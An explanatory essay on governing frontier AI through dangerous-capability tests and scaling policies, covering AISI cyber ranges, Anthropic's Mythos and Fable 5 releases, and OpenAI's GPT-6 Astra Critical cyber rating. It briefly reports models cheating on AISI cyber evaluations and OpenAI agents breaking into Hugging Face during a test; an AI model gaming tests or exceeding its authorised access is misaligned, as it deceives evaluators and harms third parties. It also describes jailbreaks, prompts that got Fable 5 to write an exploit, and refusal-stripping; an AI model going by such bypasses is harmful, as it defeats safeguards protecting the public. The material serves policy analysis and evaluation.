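# Governing open-weight and proprietary frontier AI models through dangerous-capability testing and scaling policies

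## How a test result becomes a release decision

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer these proprietary models only through a hosted service, such as a chat website or a programming interface. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, and Mistral in France, have put the weights of major models online for anyone to download. Such models are open-weight, whatever use their licences permit.

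Open weights have clear advantages, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host the model privately, so no data goes to the developer. They can adapt it to their own work and pay only for the computing, and no supplier can change or retire the version they depend on. Some safety research also needs the weights.

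The skill that helps a security engineer find a hole in a network also helps an intruder find it. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations before a release to test whether a model can cause, or help someone cause, a specified serious harm. The larger developers also have written rules for what they do next based on the results. Anthropic calls its rules a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework, and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework. Here, "scaling policy" refers to any of them.

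### From a named harm to a system card

To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, the developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might do what with the AI, such as a small criminal group using it to break into company networks. Next, the developer sets a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes this as a level of ability that "could enable catastrophic harm". The threshold has to be specific enough to test. "Good at hacking" is too vague, but "can take over a defended company network without human help" might be specific enough.

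If testing shows that the model falls clearly short of the policy's threshold for a dangerous capability, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes close enough that testers can't rule out the dangerous capability, the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

The type of safeguard matters a great deal once weights are public. Developers add built-in safeguards to the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Service-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, identity checks and bans. A developer can also offer the model, or its riskiest abilities, only to selected users. A thief who copies the weights escapes every service-level safeguard, so the early policies also set security requirements for the weights file.

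Someone then has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains given how well the safeguards actually work. Based on that judgement, the developer releases the model, releases it to a few users, postpones the release or stops. With the release, it publishes a system card, which reports the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning.

The judgement of residual risk seems to be the least clearly defined part of a release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published policies, including OpenAI's, against risk-management criteria. At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group weighs the two. The assessment gave this arrangement 25% on whether a developer pairs each capability level with a safeguard level and shows, by explicit risk modelling, that the pair keeps the remaining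 risk under a preset limit. OpenAI's pairing was only a guideline, and the policy gave no criteria for the advisory group's decision. Two people could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about the release, with no written rule to settle it. The assessment also objected to OpenAI's use of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, because it lets one company's risk tolerance shift with what others do.

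Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at an AI summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their own policies. METR compared the first three policies that August and found that they shared the same basic structure. The harms they covered included help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) and the automation of AI research. By March 2025, METR (2025) was able to compare twelve policies, including new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Several companies have since rewritten theirs. The first three companies all kept the weights of their strongest models private and wrote their policies with closed-weight models in mind.

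### One test in detail: The Last Ones

AISI's earlier cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that they are too simple, unlike real attacks, and include little that resembles defensive monitoring. A real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines and keep track of what worked. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and runs a tool-using agent in them. The agent is a model connected to tools such as a terminal, and it acts over many steps without human intervention.

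The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI's specialists built in weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone, scanning, reading the results and trying different approaches. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The only feedback the agent gets on the task is whether it has finished. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

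The same model takes a different path each time, so AISI repeats the run, usually ten times for recent models, and reports how many runs finish the whole attack and the average number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. It was the first model to finish the attack. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

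The average number of steps completed measures how far a typical run gets. This is useful while no model can finish, because it registers progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But the steps differ in difficulty, so completing 22 out of 32 doesn't mean achieving 69% of a successful attack. Full completions measure how often the agent carries out the whole attack, which is much closer to what an attacker wants. The Mythos results show why it helps to have both measures. Of its ten runs, the three that finished account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The model either finished or typically got stuck a little past the middle, and few runs, if any, may have ended near the overall average. AISI points out that the record of steps doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or has the skill but loses track of a long plan.

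Ten runs is also a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The difference between 3 and 6 successes is too small on its own to be confident that the newer checkpoint was better. The improvement is believable because the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never completed it.

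A 30% success rate is less reassuring for a release decision than it may seem, because an attacker may be able to retry. If runs are independent and failure carries no penalty, an attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries.

#### Why the effort of the testers matters

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through better prompts, better tools, more computing power and sometimes retraining. A score describes a model's performance under one set of conditions, and restrictive conditions produce a low score. For example, AISI's narrower cyber tests normally cap each task at 2.5 million tokens, a limit AISI deliberately keeps low to compare models over the years. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

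McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with token budgets far above the usual level. They let models summarise their earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory, and on most of the task sets they compared runs with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct. The gains varied by task. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on a set of hard mathematics problems, while nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points on one set of software-engineering tasks. Cyber tasks also gained substantially, and on 71 capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

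On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and that the Mythos Preview checkpoint, the newest, had done so because it was already completing most of the chain. They also found that newer models generally reach higher scores when the token budget is large, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate each generation's ability by more than it did the previous generation's.

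If testers stop early, they may record a model as below a threshold it has crossed, and attackers are not bound by the testers' budget. Tests sometimes overstate a model's capability too. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test can be credited with a skill it never used.

#### What an undefended network leaves out

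The Last Ones is a cyber range with no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, a burst of failed logins might bring an analyst who cuts the machine off and resets the passwords, ending the attack at step five. The agent also starts with a foothold in the network, so it never has to break in.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network. AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. That caution seems right, because the score has two errors and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. It understates what the model can do because the token budget was small, and overstates how well the model would do in a real company because the test had no defenders.

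AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with much stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wants the result read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a claim about the models' ability, since better tools or a larger budget could only help.

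Using the result of AISI's cyber range test to forecast real attacks requires more care. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one Windows protection for login secrets because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

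### What changes when the weights are public

If a developer learns after release that a criminal gang is using its proprietary model to attack companies, it can read the gang's requests, ban the accounts, tighten the filters, retrain the model or withdraw it. If the model's weights are public, the developer can do none of this, because the gang has its own copy on its own machines.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it, because filters and account bans only work for someone who controls access. The developer may put filters on its own hosted copy, but an attacker will use another. It also can't repair the copies people already have by releasing a corrected version, or recall them, because people can pass the file on indefinitely. AISI describes these options as "lost permanently", and *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*,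 a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, likewise places the capabilities of such models beyond any developer's control. RUSI's proposed response starts with the British government clarifying how investigators' legal powers apply, before criminal use becomes routine.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, often removing its refusals with little effort. Only the safeguards built into the model remain when someone downloads it. AISI got past refusals without retraining when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in 2026. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), but complied after testers asked again a few times.

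The developer of a proprietary model can test it roughly as customers will use it, with safeguards in place. Before publishing weights, a developer has to estimate how dangerous other people could make the model by modifying it. One way to do this is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer itself retrains the model for harmful tasks. If testers miss a dangerous ability because their budget was too small, the operator of a hosted service can add safeguards once it is discovered. The publisher of weights can issue a warning but cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

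Safeguards on a hosted service can still be bypassed, though. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which covers AISI's findings up to December 2025, reports that every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The safeguards had improved in that AISI's testers needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safety rules across many different requests.

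Hosting also gives defenders more time. The frontier lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a proprietary one. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate rests mainly on one open-weight model, GLM-5.2 of June 2026, which did about as well as a proprietary model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on the ranges. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and says the figures can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps at the frontier. But Haigh, who cited a lag of 4 to 6 months, expects open models to reach cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If he is right, a developer that restricts access to a dangerous model gives defenders some months to patch their systems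 before similar abilities are available without restrictions.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts to do serious harm with a model, and 30% of them, or 300, would succeed if the model had no safeguards. A hosted service that blocks 99% of those successes would leave 3, while a published model stripped of its safeguards would leave all 300.

With N for the number of attempts, p for the share that would succeed without safeguards and b for the share of those successes that the safeguards block, the harmful successes number

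N × p × (1 − b).

The blocking rate b is 0.99 for the hosted service and 0 for the stripped model. N and p are the same for both, so the hundredfold gap comes entirely from the blocking rate. If the service blocks 90%, 30 attacks get through and the gap is tenfold. If it blocks 50%, 150 attacks get through and publication doubles the harm.

The 99% figure may be plausible against attackers who each work alone. But the formula applies one rate to every attempt, and that assumption fails when attackers share a universal jailbreak. If a working bypass reaches the people behind 100 of the 1,000 attempts before the developer closes it, those attempts produce 30 successes and the other 900 produce about 3. The total of 33 is eleven times the original figure. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the filter's usual strength, and a developer can't make such repairs once it has published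 the model's weights.

N would not stay the same either, because a service that checks identities deters some attackers and private copies are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was considerably weaker on The Last Ones, so an attacker who switches to it may get more attempts at a lower p. The example also assumes that every attacker strips the safeguards without damaging the model, and that each success does equal harm. It also counts all 300 successes against the release. If the same attackers could have achieved 200 of them with an older model that was already free to download, the marginal risk of publication is 100 successes.

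## Claude Mythos: restricted access under Anthropic's scaling policy

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. When Anthropic introduced the model in April 2026, only a selected group of users had access. In June, Anthropic released a stronger successor in two forms, one of them available to everyone. Three days later, it switched both off because of a US government order. Anthropic could make each of these changes because it had not released the weights.

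### A pledge with conditions

Anthropic used to promise in its scaling policy that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise when it took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps this design. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

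Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

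The policy still contains two conditional promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In any other case, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

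These conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The first promise also binds it least when the race is closest, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The 2025 assessment of safety frameworks objected to OpenAI's use of marginal risk because it lets one company's risk tolerance shift with what others do, and the same objection applies here. Anthropic gave up its old promise of both indefinite halts and short delays, but its argument works better against the halts, because a delay of a few weeks or months would leave it in the race.

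The policy relies on public reporting in place of the promise. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that it had met two of these goals by launching a set of "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

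Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one new model, a Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has deployed to the public and some it uses only internally. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The first report came out in February 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later release, refers to another from August.

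Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. Outside review is required only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic, which wants to sell the model, therefore mostly makes the residual-risk judgement itself, even though this is the vaguest step in a release decision.

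The policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattack, the ability that set Mythos Preview apart, and the changelog lists no such threshold since the February rewrite. Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos Preview on a judgement made outside these thresholds.

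### What the June tests found

Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to making such weapons. It must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy one from start to finish without recruiting any of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

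Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes one model in two configurations. Mythos 5 is for selected partners, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic did much of the weapons testing on an earlier version not trained to refuse harmful requests, so the results show roughly what someone with direct access to the weights could get from the model.

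CB-1 was the easier threshold to judge. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91; Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. It did worse at designing DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, producing workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic says it can't be fully certain that the model is past CB-1 but treats it as if it were. The company therefore applies its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on requests and answers, a reward programme for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

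The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in plant biology. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop pathogen. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

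The exercise had only six teams, so its result is little more than a hint. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's reading, but also with specialists keeping a modest advantage. Because every team had the model, the exercise didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

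Other tests gave similar results. With the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an RNA sequence design problem that 57 leading people in the field had attempted. The model's average was above the 75th percentile of the human scores for design and above the 90th for prediction. Experts who probed the model for help with weapons called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

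Mythos 5 was weak at planning and invention. It recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything the reviewers thought new. Experts repeatedly had to make it revise optimistic plans, and it sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In a trial where five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and could probably make a novel weapons project materially more likely to succeed.

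### Whether the CB-2 judgement holds

Taken literally, the definition supports Anthropic. It requires the model to replace a leading specialist across a whole project, and the tests showed that it could do so in a few areas at most. A team would still need someone with rare skills to catch the model's errors and supply the new ideas.

Some of the further reasons are weaker. Anthropic argues that getting the best science out of a model takes scientific expertise and skill with language models, and that results worsen quickly when the user steers badly. That matters for CB-1, where the attacker may have only an undergraduate degree, but less for CB-2, where the attacker has PhDs on staff and could hire people who know how to use the model. Anthropic itself expects better tools and prompts to fix some of the faults its testers found, such as invented citations. It also points out that it couldn't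 check the designs in a laboratory before launch, but that isn't evidence that they wouldn't work.

The burden of proof has also shifted. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under the current policy, the test is only whether Anthropic believes the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic now places Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2, an assessment that would hardly have met the earlier standard.

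The threshold itself has also changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. The June finding about well-resourced attackers comes close to that description. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then reworded CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card. It said the new wording was meant to track the threat more closely. Testing was probably under way by then, but the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. The wording also has a gap, because a model might double a team's chance of success, and so greatly raise the risk, yet stay below CB-2 if the team still needed a specialist.

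A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have changed little in Anthropic's own plan, which is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Fable 5 already had new filters for advanced biology. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, and calls for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require security at about level four on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for instance by theft. If it had declared CB-2 crossed, it would have had to admit that it fell short of its own recommendation.

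Anthropic rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model. That rating depends much more on the filters and on keeping the weights from being stolen than on exactly where the CB-2 threshold lies. A developer that publishes its weights has neither protection, so it would have to base its release decision on the uplift finding alone.

### One set of weights, two products

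Fable 5's main extra safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it enters a risky field. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. The API refuses blocked requests by default. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although it has the same weights as Mythos 5.

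Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who finds a small gap in the filter then tends to reach only harmless material, but ordinary users have more of their harmless requests blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of biology questions that send a user down to Opus 4.8 as sometimes comically broad. Anthropic began a trusted access programme that gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5's abilities in their field.

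Users of Fable 5 also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company loses customers over this requirement but can use the data to study and fix jailbreaks. Such records should be especially useful against biological weapons, because a weapons project takes many steps and a single question can look like ordinary research. A host that notices a pattern over several weeks can ban the account and look for others like it.

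Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers the next generation, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards.

### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June, Mythos 5 returned for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

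A report by Amazon researchers set off the order. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

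Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its major models and cannot recall them afterward. If Anthropic's account is right, the order took away an ability that attackers could get from other models, including Kimi K2.7.

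The government's caution has some merit. When a bypass is found three days after launch, nobody can be sure how far it extends, and access to a hosted model can be restored once that is known. But the order also took Mythos 5 from the partners who were using it to defend critical software, and the published evidence for the order is thin. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Relations between the company and the government were already bad. Bove notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

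To bring Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That result is little evidence of how well it blocks other techniques, and the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. No tester had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June.

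Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. It is hard to see how these commitments addressed the original worry about foreign nationals, since Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

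Part of the trouble was that developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it opens up
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria. The first measures a form of marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score on it will fall as freely available models improve, even if the harm the jailbreak allows stays the same.

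### The November delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He made the announcement in an essay that also proposes new laws.

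Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge, arguing that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. The six-week delay is compatible with that argument because it is short. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, so six weeks is about a fifth to a third of that gap. Anthropic can delay that long once or twice, but probably not regularly unless its rivals slow down too.

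Amodei presented the delay as a choice, but Anthropic may be close to one of its policy's own triggers. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and it attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The policy's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in the rate of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. However, that threshold covers capabilities as a whole, and its baseline is progress made without much help from AI. In July Anthropic had also narrowed the threshold to exclude cases where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Even so, METR's estimate is close enough that Anthropic should explain why the doubling METR found does or doesn't count.

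The second commitment addresses that speed-up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Business Standard describes the wait as a company experiment with no shared standard or outside enforcement. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days apart, so the wait would cover about a sixth of a similar gap between releases. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

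## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for cyberattack

Anthropic's scaling policy has no capability threshold for cyberattack, while OpenAI's has two, High and, above it, Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's policy can permit the release of a model with that rating.

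### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest public text. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its later posts about Astra repeat version 2's definition of Critical almost word for word.

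The framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In the cyber definitions, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

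| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do (either is enough) | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
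| During development | Security controls that meet the High standard | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, whatever the release plans |
| Before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against the model causing harm by itself | The development safeguards already apply |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

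A zero-day exploit against a well-defended system can fall under either High or Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, gives working exploits of this kind as an example of High. A Critical rating requires the model to develop them for "many" such systems without human help, but OpenAI gives no number for "many".

The halt is the strictest requirement in the framework, but it lasts only until OpenAI defines a Critical standard. The 2025 text has long lists of example safeguards for High but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

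The Safety Advisory Group weighs the reports on capabilities and safeguards, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

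### From suspicion to release in 27 days

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

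OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test in July. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

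On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. The model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two zero-days during the test.

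Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host machine after the browser opened an HTML file. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control. These results are alarming, but they cover one browser and one operating system, and the definition of Critical requires many systems. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or chose to be cautious.

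Whether OpenAI followed its own halt clause is debatable. Some Astra training and testing continued after 7 August, and on 18 August OpenAI still described changes to the framework in the future tense. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until the Critical standard existed. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that the framework requires extra safeguards during the development of a model that is only forecast to reach that level.

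The September post says that safeguards for a Critical model must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. If that counts as a standard, OpenAI met the clause on the day it declared the rating. But the standard is thin, because the post doesn't specify how well the safeguards must achieve these aims.

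### Keeping attackers from using Astra

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. On the company's own jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time.

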